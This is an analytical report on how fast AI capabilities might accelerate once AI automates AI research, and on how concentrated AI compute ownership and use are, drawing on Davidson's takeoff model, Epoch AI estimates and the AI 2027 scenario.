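# Takeoff speed and the concentration of AI compute

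## What takeoff speed and compute concentration mean

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities rise once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Compute concentration is the share of the world's AI computing power that the largest few actors hold. The two are linked because developers need chips to test ideas, train models and, increasingly, run the AI systems that help with the research. If a handful of companies hold most of the chips, their choices may determine how fast the whole field advances. Researchers disagree about whether concentration makes takeoff faster or slower, and some think the effect is mainly the reverse, with a fast takeoff concentrating the industry.

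*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) traces the idea of a takeoff to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The term now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

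### Speed, dates and jumps

Takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI advances from one level of capability to a higher one, is easy to confuse with timelines, which forecast when a given level will arrive. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates both. His model's median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, which is a timeline. Its median for the time between AI that could automate a fifth of those tasks and AI that could automate all of them was about three years, which is a takeoff speed. Forecasters have since moved their timelines much earlier, but that alone does not determine whether the three-year estimate should change.

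In Davidson's model, if fully capable AI is easy to build, it arrives sooner and takeoff also tends to be faster, because the gap between partly capable and fully capable systems is smaller.

A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, treats a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden jump above the previous trend. Davidson's model assumes that capabilities improve smoothly with research effort, yet the fastest tenth of its simulated takeoffs took 0.8 years or less. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects both an intelligence explosion and a discontinuity, while Paul Christiano expects the explosion without the discontinuity. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still foresees fast growth, with the economy doubling every few weeks or months.

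### How people measure a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his ranges: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also defines a "crossover", the point after which most of the system's improvement comes from its own work rather than other people's work on it. In this report, "AI does much of the work of improving AI" means roughly the same thing.

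Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to when it could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they tried. He admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes such as automated driving could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

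In that definition, "automate" requires both AI good enough to do the tasks and enough chips to run a copy for every worker it would replace, so the measure already depends partly on the quantity of compute.

His estimate divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" it takes to train the fully capable system than the 20% one. Effective compute is the physical computing used in training, scaled up for better algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the computing a task needs counts as a doubling. His best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. With human investment alone, covering that distance takes about eight years. Letting AI automate part of the research, and part of the economy that pays for it, cuts his best-guess case to five years. A large set of simulations over the uncertain inputs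 gives the median of about three years, but a tenth of runs exceed 12 years, a spread wide enough that the median should not be quoted without it.

Bostrom starts measuring takeoff at roughly the point where Davidson stops, so a takeoff can be slow by one measure and fast by the other. Davidson guesses that going from fully capable AI to superintelligence would take less than a year.

Christiano instead measures takeoff by economic growth. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, summarize his test: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. They point out that this measure and Bostrom's can give different answers if the rapid gains happen inside laboratories before anyone deploys the systems. The question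 here concerns what happens inside laboratories, so "takeoff speed" below always refers to capabilities, and economic growth is treated only as a separate consequence.

### What compute does

Compute is the chips, data centers and power that train and run AI. Because chips differ, analysts often convert them into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, converts them by comparing how many low-precision operations each chip can perform per second. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

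A developer can spend this capacity in several ways:

- training the models that it will release;
- running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that never reach the public;
- running AI systems as researchers and engineers;
- serving customers.

All but the last count as research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final training runs of the models it released. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the actual computation. Still, most of the budget goes to exploration, which a count of giant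 training runs would leave out.

AI researchers are the newest item on the list. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labor, and that its heaviest users consume more than $7,000 of model output a day at list prices. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the 3.1 figure measures work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. That seems right, but the distinction matters less for compute, because an agent uses chips whether or not its work is good.

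### The software feedback loop

In the software feedback loop, AI finds better algorithms, which make still better AI on the same hardware. Suppose a developer gets no new chips. Its AI systems can still propose changes to the way it trains models, write the code, and test the changes on some of its existing chips. The changes that work go into the next model. That model is better at research, or it needs less compute to run, so more copies fit on the same chips. Either way, the developer has more research capacity for the next round.

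Each cycle of the loop is short. Davidson and colleagues put the time needed to train a new leading model at about three months, and the time for improvements made after the main training at much less. They compare this with two slower loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and factories need many months to produce a new stock. In the other, robots build more chip factories, each of which takes years.

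The feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research has little effect until AI does much of that research. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, and the next improvement arrives barely sooner. If the tool did most of the staff's work, the same 10% gain would matter much more.

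Even full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because good ideas get harder to find. The loop speeds up only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. Otherwise, progress surges at first and then slows. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

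### Owning compute, using it, and using it for research

There are at least three lists of who has AI compute, and they look quite different, though people quote compute shares as if there were only one. OpenAI and Anthropic use enormous amounts of compute but own very little of it; they rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company in its ownership data, so Oracle counts as a large owner even though it mainly rents its AI chips out. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can't use all of Google's chips because advertising, search and cloud customers take a share.

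Developers use only part of their compute for research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers, after giving research the larger share in 2024. A developer with an even split could in principle double its research compute overnight by turning customers away, which is one version of a "compute overhang". Research compute matters most directly for takeoff speed, but it is also what developers disclose least about. Ownership matters less directly, because owners could cut off the developers who use their compute.

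Compute is also only one thing that can be concentrated. Richard Ngo, a writer on AI, has proposed replacing the contrast between fast and slow takeoffs with one between concentrated takeoffs, inside one organization in one country, and distributed ones. Matthew Barnett, in *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, replies that the word is too vague for the job, and separates three meanings:

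- **Development:** how far a few actors build the most advanced models.
- **Services:** how far a few companies host the models and sell access to them.
- **Control:** how far a few people decide what the AI systems actually do.

Barnett sees clear signs that development is concentrating and moderately strong evidence that services are too, but control looks diffuse because a very large number of users direct the systems they rent. A commenter objected that control depends on the other two, since whoever dominates development or hosting can cut everyone else off during a takeoff, and probably would. Barnett replied that Amazon hosts other companies' servers but leaves them in charge of what they run because it depends on their payments.

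That argument works for ordinary business but is weaker for a takeoff, when a developer might come to value its chips more for running its own AI researchers than for the revenue they bring in. Control could then suddenly become as concentrated as development. Compute concentration belongs mainly under Barnett's heading of development, and a finding about it does not carry over to his other two headings without further argument.

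### Putting a number on concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top-five share, which is the combined share of the five largest holders. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of every holder's percentage share, so one big holder raises it far more than several small ones with the same total. It ranges from near zero, when there are many tiny holders, to 10,000, when there is only one. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same score.

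Take three invented industries, each with twenty small developers that hold 1% of the compute apiece. Larger developers hold the remaining 80%.

| How the larger developers split their 80% | Top-five share | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized holders with the same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with 16% each | 80% | 1,300 | 7.7 |
| One with 60%, four with 5% each | 80% | 3,720 | 2.7 |
| One with 32%, three with 16% each | 81% | 1,812 | 5.5 |

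The top-five share can be the same for five near-equal rivals as for one giant with four followers. It also changes little when several developers pool their compute under one project. In the last row, two of the top five developers from the first row have pooled their chips, which raises the top-five share by one point and the Herfindahl index by nearly 40%. The index is the better guide for arguments about rivalry, or about what a single project could do with its chips.

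Neither measure is useful unless it is clear what the total includes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, but its share of the compute used by the five leading laboratories alone would be more than a quarter.

### Which way the influence runs

The claim that concentration and takeoff speed go together could mean that concentration affects takeoff speed, that takeoff speed affects concentration, or that something else affects both, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

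High concentration and rising concentration can affect the pace of takeoff differently. In a simple version of Davidson's Open Philanthropy model, before AI automates anything, the effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year while developers can still raise that run's share of the world's chips. Once that share can't rise further, growth drops to about two and a half times a year. The extra growth comes from concentrating chips, so a world that enters takeoff with its chips already concentrated in one run has less of that growth left to gain, though it may have other advantages.

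By contrast, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that pace affects how widely capability spreads only indirectly, if at all. Progress could accelerate uniformly across projects, and then even an explosion would not give any project the chance to pull ahead.

Takeoff speed and concentration could also plausibly share a cause. High fixed costs keep most competitors out, and if those costs are high because advanced AI is hard to build, Davidson's model also predicts a slower takeoff. Concentration and a slow takeoff would then appear together although neither caused the other. A discontinuity would instead produce a fast takeoff and a single leader together, since one project would presumably reach the jump first.

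No published study appears to measure the whole path from compute shares to takeoff speed, so people argue about it one step at a time. Some think concentration speeds takeoff, because one developer with many chips can run larger experiments and more AI researchers than several developers with a few chips each. Others think concentration slows takeoff, because fewer developers means fewer independent lines of research and less pressure to hurry. A third view is that a fast takeoff concentrates capability, because the leader pulls away before anyone can copy it. Someone who holds both the first and third views would expect concentration and fast takeoff to reinforce each other.

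## How concentrated AI compute is, and who uses it

Five American technology companies own most of the world's AI chips, but the developers of the most capable models probably use less than half of them. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which estimates ownership and use separately. Few companies disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch estimates the numbers from sales, electrical power and spending.

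### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google had the most, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holding at about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those come from Google's own TPU chips.

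Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses chip sales to estimate who owns the chips. Nvidia makes most of them, and it tells investors that its biggest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. Analysts gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data center sales in 2024, but the same share in 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom, so Epoch estimates about 13% for 2025. For custom chips, Epoch counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium chip as Amazon's.

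The 71% figure is probably more reliable than the rise from 63%, because there is little evidence on Oracle's purchases before 2025 and the series covers only two years.

The share of AI compute owned by the big five companies may not keep rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, customers outside the big five led the growth in Nvidia's data center sales. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, also planned to start selling them directly to Anthropic. If developers buy their own chips, the five companies' share of ownership falls, even if each developer uses the same amount of compute as before.

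H100 equivalents are also an imperfect unit because they ignore a chip's memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, so it is less reliable for estimating how many AI researchers a fleet of chips could run.

Epoch AI now estimates that five hyperscalers own 71% of global AI compute. Lower figures are still in circulation, probably because of a counting error. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the group found on April 15, 2026 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. This added about a million H100 equivalents, or 5%, to the world total, which would reduce a true share of 71% to just under 68%. That fits the headline Epoch AI ran the day before the correction, "Five hyperscalers now own over two-thirds of global AI compute", though the summary below it now gives 71%. "Over 60%" would also fit the uncorrected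 figure, but Epoch AI uses the same phrase for the share of compute that comes from Nvidia's chips, regardless of who owns them.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies owned a little over 5% at the end of 2025, but that estimate excludes smuggled chips, and a chip may be in a different country from its owner.

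### Who uses them

Epoch AI's explorer of chip users, launched in September 2026, covers five developers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought. The table combines the explorer's figures with the estimates for 2024 in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The world share is based on the assumption that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025.

| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100 equivalents) | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 | Share of world compute in operation | Research share, 2025 |
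|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | about half |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | undisclosed |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | about 60% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | undisclosed |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | undisclosed |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the better ones because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that capacity into a number of chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

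The Anthropic number depends on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip. A total above a million H100 equivalents is plausible, since the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic alone held about 470,000.

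The estimate for DeepMind starts with Google's 5 million H100 equivalents, assumes that about 69% were running, and gives DeepMind 46% of those. The 46% involves a lot of guesswork. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, and Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half. The estimate for Meta is also uncertain because nobody outside the company knows how it divides its chips between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI's range is much narrower because most of its chips are in two well-documented data centers in Memphis, though the documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000.

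The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38% of the assumed world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had already concluded that the five developers probably used less than half. The main uncertainty is how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, 16 million of those were running. If it takes six months, only 12 million were, and 6.1 million would be just over half. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, so the five probably still used less than half.

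The rest of the world's compute goes to smaller language-model companies, openly available models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Some compute can move quickly from one frontier developer to another without changing owners. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of the Memphis data centers, and part of a larger one nearby, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone is equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, nearly half of what SpaceXAI had used at the end of 2025.

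Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. Google owns a quarter and the other four owners hold a combined 46%, so the Herfindahl index for ownership is at least 1,150. The five developers contribute only about 325 points to the index for use. No full breakdown of the other users exists, but the total could reach 1,150 only if one of them had more compute than OpenAI. Among the five developers alone, the index is about 2,200, which is between the values for four and five equal rivals. No single developer was far ahead at the end of 2025, although a project that pooled all five fleets would have had 3.5 times OpenAI's compute.

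That comparison leaves out China. Epoch AI (2026) began with American developers because it knows that part of the industry better. It believes these five had the most compute, but it also counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers.

### How much goes to research

OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and customers, which implies that it was using about 900,000 H100 equivalents for research at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's 2025 compute spending included $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving customers. If Anthropic divided its chips in the same proportion, it had roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents for research. That is about 80% of OpenAI's research compute, although Anthropic's total compute was less than 70% of OpenAI's.

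DeepMind may have had more than either. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported almost $17 billion of spending for 2025 in a category that mostly covers shared AI research. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence for about a million H100 equivalents of research compute. The conversion from dollars to compute is rough because the category also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and because Google's chips cost it much less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's.

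Those three estimates total about 2.6 million H100 equivalents, or a sixth of the compute in operation. There is too little information to make similar estimates for Meta and SpaceXAI.

Some of the compute that runs a developer's models could not easily be switched to research. Microsoft's cloud runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Counting those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter, but would not increase its research capacity. Anthropic pays for the equivalent chips at its cloud partners, so the estimate of its compute includes them. They probably make up about a tenth of its total.

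### How long a rising share can speed growth

A developer's total compute, like the largest training run in Davidson's model, can grow faster than the world's supply only while its share of that supply rises. Epoch AI illustrated this in May 2026 with a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five.

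The growth rates have changed since then. Epoch AI now finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Spending growth is an imperfect guide to compute growth. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so three times the money would buy almost four times the compute. But the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in 2026, which reduces how much compute the same money buys. It therefore seems reasonable to consider both threefold and fourfold growth in compute.

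The time left is:

years = ln(final share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share grows 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from 18% to 80%, a factor of about 4.4, in 3.2 years. The table shows the same calculation for slower growth and for all five developers.

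| Developers | Share at end of 2025 | Their growth per year | Years to reach 80% | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 4× | 3.2 | early 2029 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 3× | 8.2 | early 2034 |
| All five | 38% | 4× | 1.6 | mid-2027 |
| All five | 38% | 3× | 4.1 | early 2030 |

The five together grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, going by the medians, so the third row comes closest to extending that year's trend, and it leaves very little room. Even the 80% ceiling is generous, because cloud companies have already committed much of their capacity under long contracts, and Google and Meta earn a great deal from their recommendation systems. With a ceiling of 50%, OpenAI and Anthropic would run out of room in early 2028 even if nobody else expanded faster than the world average.

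AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that the two or three largest developers would each reach 15% to 20% of world compute. Threefold growth would raise OpenAI's share from 11% to about 16% by the end of 2027, and fourfold growth would raise it to 28%. The older forecast therefore fits threefold growth better.

If the developers' compute grows fourfold a year, their rising share of AI compute accounts for about a third of that growth, measured in doublings, and chip production accounts for the rest. Once the share stops rising, their compute doubles every nine months instead of every six. They keep the gain from the larger share, but they can get it only once. At 80%, OpenAI and Anthropic would have 4.4 times the compute that a constant 18% share would give them, equivalent to being about 1.6 years ahead in chip production.

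The calculation treats world production as fixed, but demand from these developers, including any spending their rivalry provokes, helps pay for new chip factories and data centers. If production sped up, the room for growth would last longer. Epoch AI doubts that production can speed up enough, because keeping frontier compute growing fourfold after the room runs out would require the industry's capital spending, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop frontier compute growth.

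Production could also slow. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If world compute doubled each year while OpenAI and Anthropic's compute grew fourfold, the two companies would reach an 80% share in a little over two years. Their growth would then slow more sharply, with their compute doubling once a year instead of twice.

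Takeoff speed depends as much on when AI takes over much of the research as on how much compute developers have. If that happens in 2027, the leading developers may still be able to expand their compute faster than the world's supply grows, just as better AI helps them use it well. If it happens in the early 2030s, they will probably have far more chips, but their compute will grow only as fast as chip production allows. A developer that splits its compute evenly between research and customers could still turn its customers away, but the gain would equal only nine months' growth in chip production, and it would lose revenue that helps pay for its compute.

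## The case that concentration speeds takeoff

If OpenAI's compute grew only as fast as the world's, it would take about 16 months to reach the combined size of the five leading American fleets at the end of 2025. A merger could reach that size as soon as the legal and engineering work was done.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that putting all Western compute under one project would, taken alone, speed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The essay calls this effect "compute amalgamation".

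The paper describes itself as a rough research note and leaves open whether a merged project would be faster overall. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could cancel the gain from the extra chips. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. None of these doubts is about whether the extra chips themselves would help.

Forethought also points out that a larger lead over China would give the United States more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence. A merger could therefore bring takeoff forward but slow its last stage, if the people in charge used the lead to pause. The case for a faster takeoff assumes that they keep going at full effort.

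### What the extra chips buy

A merged project could train a larger model than any of its members could alone, or train the same model sooner. Faster training matters because the length of a training run limits how quickly one generation of AI can help build the next. With four times as many chips, a run could in principle finish in a quarter of the time. The actual speedup would be smaller because chips training the same model have to keep exchanging results.

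The benefit for experiments is less obvious. Suppose four developers each have 200,000 chips for experiments, and a serious test of a new idea takes all 200,000 for a month. Each developer can run 12 tests a year, so the four can run 48 in total. Merging doesn't increase that total, but the merged project learns from all 48 tests and can use some of them for new ideas instead of repeating what a rival has already tested. It can also use all 800,000 chips at once to finish in one month a test that would have taken any one developer four months.

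The value of those bigger tests depends on how well small experiments predict results at full scale. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider this unresolved. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest ones. If they are, developers with few chips will struggle to find out which of their ideas are good, and concentration will matter more.

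### A workforce of millions

The third use for the chips is to run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how many a single developer could run, using OpenAI as their example:

1. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.
2. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day.
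3. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

The second step is the weakest, so the estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction. That gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ today.

This is an estimate of what the hardware could support if AI systems were as good as top human researchers and needed about as much compute to run as today's models. Systems that good might need more. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which would leave none for its customers.

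A developer with 20 million AI researchers wouldn't have enough chips to run 20 million researchers' worth of experiments. With OpenAI's roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents for research, about 22 researchers would have to share each one. Even at the bottom of the range, there would be two per chip. Computing time would probably be much scarcer than ideas for using it. Merging similar developers wouldn't change the number of researchers per chip, but it would let the most promising experiments use a much larger stock of chips.

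On this estimate, pooling compute would expand a developer's research workforce far less than automation would. A developer that went from a few thousand human researchers to 20 million AI ones would multiply its workforce several thousandfold without merging with anybody. Joining three equal rivals would then multiply it by four. If an intelligence explosion is possible, one large developer may well have enough chips to start it, and the case for concentration is mainly that a bigger project would get through it faster.

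### The research equation

To say how much faster, one needs a rule that connects research effort to progress. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of a developer's software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the research input. Chan and colleagues count only human and AI labor in E and ignore limits on compute and data. For a merger, it makes more sense to let E stand for researchers and experiments together, because pooling increases both.

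The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra input helps. When λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the speed. When λ is 0.5, doubling the input makes the speed only about 1.4 times as high, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 1, software that is twice as good grows half as fast in percentage terms for the same research input.

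Once AI does all the research, the input rises automatically. Software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so E = kA, where k depends mainly on how many chips the developer has. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. In the software feedback loop, growth speeds up as the software improves if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

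In their own illustration, Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those numbers, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times faster after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the reasons extra researchers should be less useful. One likely reason for the high estimate is that researcher numbers and compute grew together in the historical data, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips. This is a serious problem for predicting what AI researchers could do on a fixed stock of chips. It is less serious for a merger, which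 adds researchers and chips together, but relying on the number would still be unwise.

### Four developers or one

If four equal developers merge, the equation gives very different answers depending on how they worked before the merger. This is an illustration, not a published estimate, and the λ values of 0.5 and 1 are examples.

If the developers shared nothing before the merger, each advanced at a speed proportional to E^λ, and so did the frontier. The merged project has an input of 4E, so it advances 4^λ times as fast.

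If the projects shared everything, and their teams overlapped as much as the teams inside one big project would, then merging them changes nothing, because they already behaved like a single project with an input of 4E.

If they shared everything but worked on completely separate lines of research, their contributions added up to a total speed of 4 × E^λ. A merged project that loses this separation has a speed of 4^λ × E^λ. The merger therefore multiplies speed by 4^(λ−1), which is a slowdown when λ is below 1.

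| Before the merger, the four developers | Change in speed if λ = 0.5 | If λ = 1 | If λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nothing | 2 times as fast | 4 times | 7 times |
| Shared everything, with ordinary overlap | no change | no change | no change |
| Shared everything, with no overlap | half as fast | no change | 1.7 times |

At λ = 0.5, the same merger can double the speed of progress or halve it. Even if we knew λ precisely, we couldn't predict the merger's effect without knowing how much the developers already learn from each other, and how soon.

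Someone who favors the first row can argue that it will describe a takeoff better than it describes today's industry. At present, developers learn from rivals' products and publications and from the people they hire. But companies use new research systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that much of the automation could happen where outsiders can't see it. A developer whose AI systems make important discoveries every week has a strong reason to keep those discoveries secret. If four developers all do so, each has to find the same improvements separately, and the gain from merging is largest.

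The bottom row also assumes that the merged project's leaders manage it badly. They could keep the four teams on separate lines of research and let them share results, and then nothing would be lost. In principle, one project can work the way four independent developers do, but four rivals can't work as one project while keeping secrets from each other. I think this is the best general argument that a merger would be faster, though large organizations often find it hard to leave four competing teams alone.

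### Why one merger keeps paying

When developers merge and pool their chips, their input rises only once, but the benefit continues because k^λ multiplies the growth rate at every level of software quality. If four developers that shared nothing merge and λ is 0.5, k rises fourfold and every later stage of the loop takes half as long. A year-long stage would take six months, and a month-long stage about two weeks.

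In the 17-month example, a merger big enough to double the growth rate would cut the time to about eight and a half months. By then, the merged project would be progressing more than 20 times as fast as the original developers were at the start. Without the merger, progress at that point would be less than twice as fast as at the start.

That result depends on r being above 1. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so that r is 0.5, and that software quality is initially growing at 100% a year. Merging four developers that share nothing raises this to 200%. Ten years later, the difference in growth rates has almost disappeared, with the merged project growing at 18% a year and a developer that never merged growing at 17%. The merged project's software is still more than three times as good.

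Pooling therefore magnifies whatever the feedback loop would have done without it. It can't make a fading loop accelerate, since the number of chips doesn't appear in r. Whether r is above 1 is an empirical question, as is the related question of how far AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

A developer gains more from quadrupling its AI workforce by merging than by improving its algorithms, because finding better algorithms uses up some of the easiest improvements. If λ and β are both 1, merging quadruples the developer's growth rate, while improving the algorithms leaves it unchanged because harder problems cancel out the extra help.

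### Pooling in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month scenario, gives the most detailed picture of pooled compute. In it, China pools its compute and the United States prepares to do the same. The scenario is based on trend extrapolations and about 25 tabletop exercises, but its numbers are informed guesses.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Its government brings the country's best researchers together under DeepCent, a fictional company, and gives the group almost half of the national compute, which is only about 6% of the world total. The companies begin by sharing ideas. By the end of the year, they are sharing trained models and dividing the work between sites, so that one campus trains a new model while another runs experiments.

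The other half of China's compute stays out because it runs things like social networks' recommendation systems, or sits in small clusters far apart. This corrects the four-developer example, in which every chip joins. A country can put one organization in charge of its AI research much more easily than it can move all its chips to that organization.

In the scenario, OpenBrain, the fictional American leader, has 20% of the world's compute by August 2027. The White House draws up a plan to seize the data centers of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. This would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%. American companies hold 70% in total, but Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the remaining 20% is too scattered, too hard to secure or too important to other users to include. In one of the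 scenario's two endings, the merger goes ahead with the other companies' consent, and their leaders accept token payments for the compute and get positions in the combined organization.

The scenario compares OpenBrain's planned 50% of the world's compute with 10% for DeepCent, but the 10% is China's whole share. According to the text, DeepCent uses almost all of that share, but the figures in a note add up to 75% of it. By those figures, DeepCent has about 7.5%, so the merged OpenBrain would have nearly seven times as much compute rather than five times.

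China's experience in *AI 2027* also shows how little pooling helps a country with few chips. DeepCent has most of China's compute but less than half as much as OpenBrain, which hasn't merged with anyone. It progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because of this compute deficit. If compute explained the whole difference, λ would be 1 with DeepCent at 10% of world compute, and about 0.7 with DeepCent at 7.5%. By the same reasoning, raising OpenBrain's share from 20% to 50% would make it progress 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast. These estimates reflect what *AI 2027* assumes and aren't evidence that the assumption is right.

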